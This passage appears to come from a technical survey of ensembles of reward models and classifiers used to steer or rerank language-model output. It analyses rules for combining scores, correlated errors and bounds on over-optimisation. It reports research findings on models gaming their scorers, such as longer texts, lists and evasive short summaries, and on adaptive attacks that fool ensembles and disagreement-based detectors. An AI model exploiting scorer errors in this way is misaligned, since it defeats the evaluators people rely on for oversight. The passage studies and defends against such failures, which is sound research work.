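where δ is the accepted chance of error. More drafts call for more caution, because there are more chances for one of them to look good by luck. At δ = 0.05, going from 16 drafts to 1,600 raises the penalty by about a third. The derivation assumes independent ratings of each draft, as from a random sample of people. Three classifiers trained on the same reviews do not meet that condition, and Zou and colleagues do not claim that the guarantee carries over literally when reward-model scores replace human ratings.

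Their main rule is a compromise between the mean and the minimum:

−(1/β) · ln( average of exp(−β · s) )

Here s stands for the individual scores. The result approaches their mean as β approaches 0 and their minimum as β grows very large. At β = 1, draft Y scores higher than draft X, 0.710 to 0.706.

None of these rules helps with draft Z. Its scores are high and close together, with the same standard deviation as draft Y's, so the rules would not mark it down.

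### Weights fitted to past errors

The rules so far treat all scorers alike. Unequal weights should do better if some scorers are more accurate than others, or if two tend to make the same mistakes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Bates and Granger (1969) with proposing to set the weights from the errors' variances and covariances (a covariance measures how far two scorers' errors rise and fall together). Let C be the matrix of these variances and covariances, computed from each scorer's errors on texts with known labels. The weighted mean has the smallest error variance when the weights are proportional to C⁻¹ · **1**, where **1** is a column of ones.

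Suppose all three scorers have equally large errors, the errors of scorers 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, and scorer 3's errors are independent of both. The weights are then 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, and draft Y scores higher than draft X, 0.71 to 0.67. If scorers 2 and 3 are the correlated pair instead, scorer 1 has the largest weight and X scores higher, with 0.78. The choice of draft therefore depends on the texts used to fit the weights, which are mostly ordinary. Scorer 1 may be accurate on those texts and still overrate the texts full of superlatives that a search finds.

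Even on ordinary data, equal weights often beat more elaborate schemes, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports in its review of fifty years of work on combining forecasts. The usual explanation is error in estimating the weights. Ten scorers have 55 variances and covariances to estimate, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* notes that the estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. Equal weights are best if all the variances are equal and all the covariances are equal. Scorers that differ only in their random seed are probably close to that case.

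Tumer and Ghosh, in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, point out that a fixed weight also can't reflect a classifier that is accurate on some inputs and poor on others. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, recompute the weights for every text. Their scorers are language models that rate each text from 1 to 5, and each rating's weight is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the probabilities that the model assigns to the five ratings. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one rating therefore counts for more. This works if more confident ratings are more accurate, but text that fools a classifier often gets an extreme score, so the fooled scorer could get the largest weight.

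### Putting the scores on a common scale

All these rules assume that 0.7 from one scorer means the same as 0.7 from another. As with scorers for different attributes, equal weights favour the scorer whose ratings vary most. *CoEval* (2026) maps each judge's rating scale onto the interval from 0 to 1, which equalises the range of possible scores but not the spread of the scores judges actually give. A judge that only gives 7, 8 or 9 on a scale of 1 to 10 will still have little influence.

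Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract each scorer's average from its scores and divide by their typical spread, measuring both on texts kept out of the search. They caution that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself justify adding them. Ranks discard the distances between scores, so a draft gains as much from narrowly beating the next one as from beating it by a wide margin. If equal steps in a raw score don't stand for equal steps in quality, they recommend learning the conversion from a common target. One way to do this is isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises.

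*EvoLM* (2026) tried several ways of combining five small language-model judges. Plain averaging reached 37.9 percent on one benchmark, while the best combination rule reached 46.2 percent. Mismatched scales may explain averaging's poor result, as the paper attributes the scrambled ranking to differences in calibration.

Reward models trained on preferences have a further problem. Their usual training formula, the Bradley–Terry model, compares two answers to the same prompt x:

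p(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) )

Here r is the reward and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) from the earlier toy classifier. Only the difference between the two rewards affects training, so adding any constant C(x) to the rewards of all answers to a prompt x would fit the data just as well. Each reward model thus ends up with its own arbitrary constant for each prompt.

Suppose the scores of drafts X and Y are rewards, which have no upper limit, and scorer 3's score for each draft rises by 1.

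| | X before | Y before | X after | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The added constant raises the mean equally for both drafts, so the mean still selects the same one. The two cautious rules now select X instead of Y, although the difference between scorer 3's scores for the two drafts hasn't changed. Scorer 3 no longer affects the minimum, and the penalty now mostly reflects the added constant. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude that differing constants make the median and the minimum meaningless. Afrin and Shihab point out that correcting a scorer's overall average does not solve this, because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

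One remedy, from Eisenstein and colleagues, is to add a small training penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. This pulls the two rewards towards opposite sides of zero and so fixes the constant. Wang and colleagues instead subtract a reference reward for the same prompt. For harmlessness, this is the reward of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards for the base model's answers. A reranker can also normalise each scorer's ratings over the current drafts, as *Swiss-Knife* does, but dividing by the spread of the ratings magnifies trivial differences when the drafts are about equally good.

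Classifiers that learn from single labelled texts, such as comments marked toxic or non-toxic, don't have this arbitrary constant. If such a classifier gave 0.9 to every comment in a group that was half toxic, its training loss would be higher than if it gave them all 0.5, so training corrects the shift. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore combine scorers of this kind without adjustment. Scores from different classifiers can still differ in meaning, because a classifier trained on data that is half toxic tends to give higher scores than one trained on data that is a tenth toxic, and many classifiers are overconfident. It is worth checking on held-out texts that about 80 percent of those scored near 0.8 have the attribute.

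### The price of caution

Draft X's scores could also have a different explanation. Suppose X is an excellent review that calls a film "wickedly funny", and scorer 3 wrongly treats "wickedly" as criticism. The scores could still be 0.99, 0.75 and 0.45, but now using the mean correctly selects X, while using the minimum wrongly rejects it. The rules can't distinguish the two cases because they use only the scores, which are identical.

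Taking the minimum score rejects good text more often as the number of scorers grows. If each scorer independently gives an unfairly low score to 5 percent of good texts, at least one of three will do so for 14 percent of them, and at least one of ten for 40 percent. But adding scorers also means the minimum lets through less bad text. If each scorer independently overrates 5 percent of bad texts, three scorers will all overrate only about 1 in 8,000 bad texts. The minimum therefore suits applications where letting bad text through is much worse than losing good text, provided that every scorer is reasonably accurate.

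Caution also has a drawback when no scorer is especially bad. Tumer and Ghosh calculated how much of a single classifier's avoidable error remains after combining several classifiers whose errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed.

| Number of classifiers | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

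Under these conditions, the minimum of fifteen classifiers is worse than the mean of four, which leaves 0.25. The mean uses the information in every score, while the minimum uses only one score per text and keeps much of that score's noise. The mean's advantage disappears when a search selects for large errors in one direction, as it does in steering.

A disagreement penalty has a different bias, against unfamiliar text. Scorers trained on ordinary reviews tend to agree about ordinary reviews and disagree about anything unfamiliar, such as dialect, irony or an original metaphor. Some unfamiliar text exploits the scorers' errors and some is good writing, but the penalty lowers the score of both. A steered model would therefore probably drift towards conventional phrasing. The confidence-bound argument gives the penalty only limited support, because it shows that a draft's quality is uncertain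 when scorers disagree, not that it is low.

Discarding disputed cases avoids this bias in training but not in generation. *Judging the Judges* uses two language-model judges to score answers for reinforcement learning. When their ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, it replaces the answer's reward with the average for its group, so the answer has no influence on the update. This removed about 5 percent of the answers and gave better results than either judge alone, whereas plain averaging gave results between those of the two judges. A reranker can't discard a disputed draft neutrally, because leaving it out means choosing another one.

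### Where differences between scorers come from

No rule can detect an error that all the scorers share, so catching the error on draft Z requires a scorer that doesn't share it. Suppose a fourth scorer, trained on sarcastic posts, gives Z 0.20 and gives X and Y 0.70 each. The mean and the median still rank Z first, with scores of 0.77 and 0.96. The minimum, the geometric mean and the mean minus standard deviation now rank Y first instead. Avoiding a shared error therefore takes both a scorer that differs from the others and a rule that gives its low score enough weight.

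The simplest way to make the models differ is to change the random seed. Coste and colleagues train five reward models with identical data and settings, varying only the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Any fault in the data or the underlying language model therefore affects all five.

Training each scorer on a different part of the data makes their errors less alike, but Tumer and Ghosh warn that each scorer then learns from fewer examples, and its lower accuracy can cancel the gain. Coste and colleagues gave every scorer the full data for this reason. Hiding part of the input from each scorer or using different architectures can also make their errors less alike. The agency experiment in *Mix and Match* paired the most dissimilar scorers, a neural classifier and a plain list of verbs.

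Most current scorers start from a pretrained language model, so they can share blind spots even before fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models with different seeds, which changed both the starting values and the sample of web text. The resulting scorers were more diverse than scorers that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Using models from different developers is less expensive. *CoEval* selects its judges from distinct model families to keep a family's common biases from reinforcing one another. Averaging the judges' scores then cancels opposing biases, as *CoEval* reports for their preferences about length. Models from different developers may still make the same errors, because the developers may use much of the same public text.

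Scorers can also differ in the labels they learn from. Star ratings, paid annotators and another model's judgements each introduce different mistakes, and scorers trained on the same labels tend to learn the same mistakes whatever their architecture. Training scorers on labels from different sources reduces this risk but can change what they measure. If one toxicity classifier learns from comments that at least half of the annotators found toxic, and another from comments that any annotator found toxic, they will disagree about mild insults even when both work perfectly. Taking the minimum score would then enforce the stricter definition, and a disagreement penalty would treat the difference in definition as a sign of error.

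## How much protection is left when the scorers share errors?

Five scorers that partly make the same mistakes protect less than five independent ones. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much less when a system reranks finished drafts by their average score. They assume that the scores are already on a common scale, and split the score that scorer j gives a draft into three parts:

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

Here q is the draft's true quality. The prompt offset bⱼ is the same for every draft for one prompt, so it can't change which draft has the highest average, just like the arbitrary constants in reward models. The error eⱼ differs from draft to draft and averages zero over the drafts the base model would write for that prompt. It can change which draft has the highest average, even if all the scorers share it.

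### Counting correlated scorers

When a system averages J scorers, the search can exploit only the average of their errors. Suppose each error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing the sum of errors by J divides its variance by J²:

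Var(average error) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² · ( 1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J )

With uncorrelated errors this is σ²/J, and with perfectly correlated errors it stays at σ², however many scorers there are. Setting the result equal to σ²/J_eff gives the number of independent scorers that would do equally well:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent scorers can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ, the correlation between their errors, is positive. At a correlation of 0.6, five scorers count as about 1.5 independent ones, and a million count as about 1.7.

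Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even when all nine gave the same verdict, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

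Kohli's estimate may be a little too pessimistic, because a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most. If people split almost evenly, nine models that give the minority answer haven't clearly made a mistake. But the models do seem to share a bias, because about half of the wrong verdicts on the 51 pairs were "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5 percent of all pairs.

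Other tasks show similar or stronger dependence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from unforeseeable events, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction. Human forecasters face such events too, but the correlations between them are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right for 98.4 percent of the questions.

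*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Replacing weak members of an ensemble with strong ones may therefore make the errors smaller but more correlated. None of these figures comes from sentiment or toxicity classifiers, so anyone building an ensemble of those would have to measure ρ on the kind of text that steering produces.

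### How far the chosen draft can be overrated

Choosing the best of K drafts favours drafts with large positive errors. Let v be the variance of the average error and b the average prompt offset. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overrating of the chosen draft, its average score minus its true quality, is at most

b + √(2v · ln K)

The main assumption is that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the expected value of exp(λ · error) must be at most exp(λ²v/2) for every number λ. The errors of different drafts need not be independent.

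The proof starts from the fact that the chosen draft's error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors. For any positive λ, exp(λ · largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ · error) over all K drafts, whose expected value is at most K · exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v · ln K).

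The table applies the bound to 32 drafts with σ = 1 and no offset. Its last two columns show the average results if true quality and errors are both normally distributed and quality also has a standard deviation of 1, as in Afrin and Shihab's simulation.

| Scorers | Correlation | v | Bound on overrating | Expected overrating | Expected quality of chosen draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
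| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.17 | 1.09 | 1.60 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 1.89 |

A perfect scorer would find a draft with an expected quality of 2.07. Going from one scorer to five correlated ones closes less than a quarter of the gap to that figure, and adding more scorers with the same correlation hardly helps, however many there are. Five uncorrelated scorers close about 70 percent of the gap. The actual overrating is well below the bound because the draft with the largest error often isn't the one with the highest score. In 120 simulated settings, the average overrating never exceeded 56 percent of the bound.

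The bound also shows how much extra searching would cancel the benefit of an ensemble. For five scorers with a correlation of 0.6, the bound reaches the single scorer's 2.63 at about 160 drafts instead of 32. If the five scorers are uncorrelated, it reaches 2.63 at 32⁵ drafts, or about 34 million. Reducing the correlation therefore gives far more protection against reranking than adding scorers.

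These calculations can badly understate the danger if large errors are more common than the normal distribution allows. Suppose all scorers overrate the same one draft in a thousand by 10 points and their errors are otherwise independent, with a total variance of 1 for each scorer. The shared error contributes 0.1 to that variance, so ρ is 0.1 and an unlimited ensemble would count as ten independent scorers. Putting v = 0.1 into the formula gives 1.18 for 1,000 drafts. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 drafts contains the error is 63 percent, and that draft would almost certainly be chosen, so the expected overrating is above 6. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab warn that a covariance alone doesn't justify the bound. They also cite a proof by Josef Chen that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models are wrong together.

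### Why disagreement misses shared errors

It would be convenient if the scorers' disagreement revealed how much error they share. Let D be the average squared distance between the individual scores for a draft and their mean. If each prompt offset is the same for all scorers, the expected value of D is

σ² · (J − 1)/J · (1 − ρ)

Adding this to the variance of the average error gives σ². Averaging therefore removes the part of each scorer's error variance that appears as disagreement and leaves the rest, which causes no disagreement. For five scorers with σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.6, averaging removes 0.32 and leaves 0.68. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the scorers disagree less (0.08), but their average is less reliable (its error variance is 0.92).

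*Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) proves that, for every draft, the squared error of the scorers' average equals their average squared error minus their disagreement. So if the scorers' individual errors are equally large on two drafts, their average is more accurate on the draft they disagree about more. A penalty on disagreement would still lower that draft's score. The penalty makes sense only if disagreement tends to come with larger individual errors, as it may on unfamiliar text.

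No statistic computed from the scores alone can solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any function h that varies between drafts and averages zero, then replacing the quality q with q + h and every error eⱼ with eⱼ − h. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same. For example, suppose a sincere review and a sarcastic one both get an average score of 1. Both may have a quality of 1, in which case the scorers are right. Or the sincere review may have a quality of 2 and the sarcastic one a quality of 0, in which case all the scorers underrate the first by 1 and overrate the second by 1. Every mean, spread and correlation computed from the scores is the same in both cases.

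Distinguishing the cases requires either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings, or an assumption about what the shared error looks like. Subtracting the outside rating from each score gives an estimate of that scorer's error, but any noise in the rating enters every estimate and looks like a shared error. Suppose five scorers have uncorrelated errors with variance 1, and the outside rating has independent noise with variance 0.5. The estimated errors will each have a variance of 1.5, and each pair will have a covariance of 0.5, giving a correlation of 0.33. The five scorers would then appear equivalent to only 2.1 scorers with uncorrelated errors.

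With two outside ratings, one can measure the scorers' average error against each rating and take the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the ratings' own errors are independent of each other and of the scorers' errors, this covariance estimates the variance of the average error without including the ratings' noise. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one noisy rating and 0.623 with two.

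A held-out classifier trained on the same reviews as the ensemble doesn't meet that condition, and it distorts the result in the opposite direction. If it makes the same error as the scorers, the subtraction removes that error and the ensemble looks better than it is. Human ratings and an exact check, such as whether an arithmetic answer is correct, are a more credible pair, but exact checks rarely exist for tone. The method also needs a lot of data. On one arithmetic task, Afrin and Shihab found that 80 pairs of answers gave a guarantee too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000.

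### A search that reacts to the scores

So far, the base model has written all the drafts before the scorers rate them. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches in which each new draft depends on earlier scores, but under a stricter condition. Given the search history, the average error of the next draft must still have an expected value of zero, and large errors must be no more likely than before.

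More samples from the base model will meet this condition if the first samples did, but revisions of the best draft so far probably won't. If that draft won because the scorers overrate superlatives, its revisions will usually contain superlatives too, so their expected error starts above zero. Token-by-token steering has this problem within every text, since each choice builds on words that earlier scores favoured.

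One could instead count every text that the steering might have produced as a candidate. With 100 options for each of 20 tokens, that is 10⁴⁰ texts, and the bound for one scorer rises from 2.63 to 13.6, which is too high to be of much use.

Gradient steering weakens the protection further. A version of PPLM with several classifiers could follow the gradient of their average score, which contains the gradient of their average error. Suppose that near the current text quality is constant, each scorer's error has a gradient of length 1, and any two of these gradients have a cosine of c. (The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) The gradient of the average error then has length

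√( 1/J + (J − 1)c/J )

This is the square root of the earlier variance factor, with c in place of ρ. For five gradients at right angles the length is 0.45, so each step inflates the average score 0.45 times as much as with one scorer. But the inflation grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas in reranking it grows only with the square root of ln K. If the gradients stay roughly constant, 22 steps with five scorers inflate the score as much as PPLM's usual ten steps do with one. The reranker in the table would need 34 million drafts to undo the same advantage. PPLM also rescales its steps to a fixed length, so the shorter combined gradient wouldn't make them smaller. Only its KL penalty and the fusion with the base model would limit how far it moves.

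If two scorers' errors increase in the same direction, c is close to 1 and even the first step gets no protection. Some experimental evidence supports the importance of c. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that ensembles of image classifiers were harder to fool when their members' gradients were more diverse.

### Inputs that fool several models

Researchers have studied this kind of search most thoroughly with images. An adversarial example is an image with changes that a person barely notices but that cause a classifier to misclassify it. The same image often fools other classifiers too, which is called transfer. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, as PPLM's hidden states can, so these experiments are more relevant to gradient steering than to reranking.

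Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different alterations of an image it takes to fool a given share of a pool of handwritten-digit classifiers. In one pool, the classifiers differed only in their random starting values, much like the reward models that Coste and colleagues trained. In a second, they also differed in training data and settings, and in a third, in architecture as well. Fooling the third pool took substantially more alterations. Diversity may not be the only reason, since this pool was also the most accurate (99.2 percent, against 98.0 for the first), and some of its members may have been harder to fool individually.

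A second experiment avoids this difficulty by following the same classifiers over time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 members of the diverse pool and trained them further on images labelled by a single "teacher" network. Afterwards, fewer alterations were enough to fool 85 percent of the pool, although each member was about as easy to fool as before. Testing the members one at a time would not have revealed the change. The shared images may have contributed as well as the shared teacher, but training several scorers on labels from one language model could weaken their combined protection in the same way.

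It is less clear that text scorers share weaknesses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar input, which is when an ensemble would be most useful. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), text tuned to please one judge model also got the highest scores from three others, though some of that text may have been better. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searched for bad answers that a particular reward model rates highly. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, and another to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the first transferred weakly to other models, and attacks did not transfer between the Nemotron reward models.

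Weak transfer helps an ensemble, because an attack that works on one member will rarely work on the rest. But each of those attacks targeted a single model. A search guided by the average of several scorers will favour the flaws they share, even if such flaws are rare.

Text that gets past a whole ensemble may also be harder for a separate scorer to catch afterwards. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 54 small image classifiers and altered images to fool up to 18 of them at once. The more classifiers they targeted, the more often the images also fooled a larger network that had not been used to alter them. By analogy, a held-out scorer is a weaker check on text guided by ten scorers than on text guided by one. The analogy is uncertain for current text scorers because most are transformers. *Devling into Adversarial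 Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found that attacks built on several models work consistently well against convolutional networks, the traditional type for images, but less predictably against transformers.

Training the members to differ helps somewhat. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that diversity shrinks the set of inputs that fool most of an ensemble, but usually requires considerably more computing or lowers accuracy considerably. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), a training method that rewards diversity raised the accuracy of five networks under one gradient attack from 37.4 to 44.2 percent. Their accuracy on unaltered images was about 94 percent. When the attacks could make larger changes, they fooled the ensemble nearly every time. The diversity of the members' predictions could still be used to flag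 many of these images as suspicious, but this may not work if the search is also designed to avoid disagreement.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reports such a search. One defence ran a classifier on an image, on a version with fewer colours and on a smoothed version, and flagged the image if the three results differed too much. The defence's developers had reported 99.74 percent accuracy in telling altered images of handwritten digits from normal ones, against static attacks, which are made without knowledge of the defence. He, Wei and colleagues used an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. They searched for images that the classifier misread in the same way in all three versions, so that the disagreement stayed below the threshold, and the defence was not effective against this search. They also combined three detectors that other researchers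 had designed independently, and fooling all three took only slightly more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone.

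## What have experiments on scorer ensembles found?

No published experiment appears to have varied only the number of classifiers for one attribute while steering a language model token by token. Such a test would have to keep the total guidance strength fixed and check the text with human judges or an unrelated scorer. Liu and colleagues suggested adding more expert pairs to DExperts but didn't try it. The agency experiment in *Mix and Match* comes closest, since a classifier and a verb list together guided the replacement of single tokens, but no held-out scorer checked the combined result.

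The nearest evidence comes from reranking. *DIRECTOR* (2022), which builds a classifier into the language model itself, contrasts it with token-level guidance, which influences every step. Reranking is therefore the milder intervention. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper limit on how far keeping the best of n drafts can move the output from the base model, measured by KL divergence:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

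This divergence is about 3.2 when choosing among 64 drafts and 8.4 when choosing among 12,500. In the earlier example with "The film was", steering at strength 4 gave a divergence of 1.09 for a single word. Steering three words with as much room for choice would move the text about as far from the base model as choosing among 64 drafts, and steering eight would move it slightly further than choosing among 12,500. An ensemble that works under reranking could therefore still fail under strong token-level steering. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to raise the score, can also move it much further than reranking usually does, so experiments with it are relevant.

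### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times as a scorer for each task, which gave them 25 scorers per task and size. They combined these into ensembles of five, some whose members had different pretraining seeds and others whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

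Two of the three tasks, TL;DR (summarising Reddit posts) and Helpfulness (writing an assistant's next reply), used reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of texts. The third, described below, used ordinary classifiers. For TL;DR, the scorers chose from up to 64 summaries, and for Helpfulness, from up to 32 replies. A larger T5 model, trained on the same preferences, then compared each chosen text with an ordinary sample from the base model.

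Scorers with similar accuracy on ordinary test data often ranked different summaries highest. The largest scorers matched people's choices between summaries 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the same one the highest score only 43 percent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26 percent if they did not.

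Each scorer also gave the summaries it selected higher scores than other scorers did. Summaries had an average reward of 0.67 before selection. When a scorer selected the best of 64, the selected summaries averaged 2.88 on that scorer, 2.63 on scorers with the same pretraining, and 2.35 on scorers with different pretraining. A held-out scorer with the same pretraining would therefore have detected less than half as much inflation as one with different pretraining (0.25 against 0.53). Anyone who checks steered text with a second toxicity classifier faces the same problem if both classifiers started from the same pretrained model.

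The table shows how often the chosen text beat an ordinary sample when the scorers had 3 billion parameters each.

| Scorer | Summaries, best of 64 (%) | Replies, best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Five pretraining seeds, median | 88.9 | 79.8 |
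| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

With five pretraining seeds, the share of summaries that failed to win fell by about a third, from 14.7 to 10 percent. The gain on replies was smaller. Because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preferences as the scorers, Eisenstein and colleagues added a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on them. Single scorers also did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks when PaLM 2 was the judge. Ensembles that varied the pretraining beat those that varied the fine-tuning on summaries, but the difference on replies was not significant.

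A single larger scorer can sometimes match or outperform an ensemble of smaller ones. Five scorers of 770 million parameters with different pretraining won 85.0 percent of comparisons on summaries and 79.2 percent on replies, close to the figures for one scorer of 3 billion. Five scorers of 220 million won 72.1 percent on summaries, compared with 79.2 percent for one scorer of 770 million.

The minimum did worst among the rules in most of these comparisons, even though the training penalty described earlier had removed the arbitrary constants that can make it meaningless. With the smallest scorers and different fine-tuning seeds, it did no better on replies than a single scorer (72.5 against 72.7 percent). It slightly beat the mean on summaries when the scorers were small and had different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that scorer variance may be a bigger problem in that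 setting, which would make a cautious rule more useful.

### Habits that every scorer rewarded

Reranking up to 64 drafts never reduced average quality as the other scorers measured it, but reinforcement learning did. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the weight on the KL penalty. A smaller weight lets the language model move further from its starting point. The table gives the larger T5 model's average rating of the replies when the scorers had 220 million parameters.

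| Weight on KL divergence | One scorer | Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | Five pretraining seeds, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With one scorer, quality was already falling at a weight of 0.05. With the ensemble of differently pretrained scorers, quality was still improving at that weight, and it fell later and much less. With larger scorers, evaluation with T5 showed no such fall for ensembles of this kind, but evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with T5. An evaluator trained on the same data as the scorers probably misses some of the flaws they reward.

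The researchers also read the texts and found recurring flaws that no ensemble had prevented. In one example from their paper, a scorer gave an off-topic reply a good rating, but the other scorers' lower ratings offset it in the average. Another reply was long-winded and didn't answer the user, yet all the scorers rated it highly.

After training with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds, about half of the assistant's replies contained lists. Only about 8 percent of replies in the preference data did, and lists were no more common among preferred replies than rejected ones, so searching the data for features that people favoured would not have predicted this habit. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In this case, people had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated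 both tendencies.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that scorers trained on the same data tend to disagree about borderline cases, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data. When that happens, the scorers agree with each other, so checking for disagreement doesn't reveal the error.

Reranking could produce some of these habits too. If the base model put lists in 8 percent of its replies, about five of 64 drafts would have one, and if the scorers all gave lists higher scores, reranking could select one nearly every time. But reranking can't double the length of a summary unless the base model already writes some that long. Token-level steering doesn't have this limit, because it can raise the probability of an extra word or a list marker at every step.

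### When the scorers are ordinary classifiers

The third task resembles toxicity and sentiment control most closely. A language model summarised news articles, and the scorers predicted whether the article supported the summary. The scorers were ordinary classifiers, trained on separately labelled examples instead of preferences. Their accuracy on test data ranged from 87 to 91 percent, depending on their size.

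Ensembles helped least on this task. In reinforcement learning, they improved only slightly on single classifiers, and varying the classifiers' pretraining worked little better than varying their fine-tuning. Whether the model was trained with any one classifier or with the whole ensemble, its summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that factual accuracy is such a narrow goal that every classifier leads to the same simple strategy of writing less. They give detailed reranking figures only for assistant replies and summaries of Reddit posts, so the comparison for classifiers comes from reinforcement learning.

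The classifiers may have been right about the short summaries. "The company cut 1,200 jobs in March" can be wrong about the number, the month or the cuts, while "The company cut jobs" can be wrong only about the cuts. The vaguer summary is less useful but more likely to be accurate, so even five perfect, independent judges of accuracy would favour it. As with "The painting good", the remedy requires a scorer for something else, in this case how much the summary tells the reader.

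Toxicity has the same weakness, because the surest way to avoid offence is to write very little. When Krause and colleagues tested GeDi, their toxicity guide sometimes produced very short texts that broke off mid-sentence. They explain that the guide couldn't assign a high probability of being harmless to a text until it had ended, so it probably pushed the language model to end early. They fixed this by adding a constant that made this probability high from the start. This weakened the filter that removes risky tokens, so they also had to make the filter stricter.

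More toxicity guides of the same kind would probably not have prevented the early endings, since each would have assigned higher confidence once the text stopped. Sentiment control is less prone to this failure because an empty text isn't positive. But a brief, generic compliment may score higher than a specific, qualified one, and several sentiment classifiers could easily share that bias.

### A more favourable result with synthetic labels

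Coste and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion from a larger search. They used a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters to generate up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The main experiments used ensembles of five scorers, each with 44 million parameters and a different fine-tuning seed. In place of human judgement, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters defined the true quality of every answer and supplied the labels for training the small scorers. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25 percent of those labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

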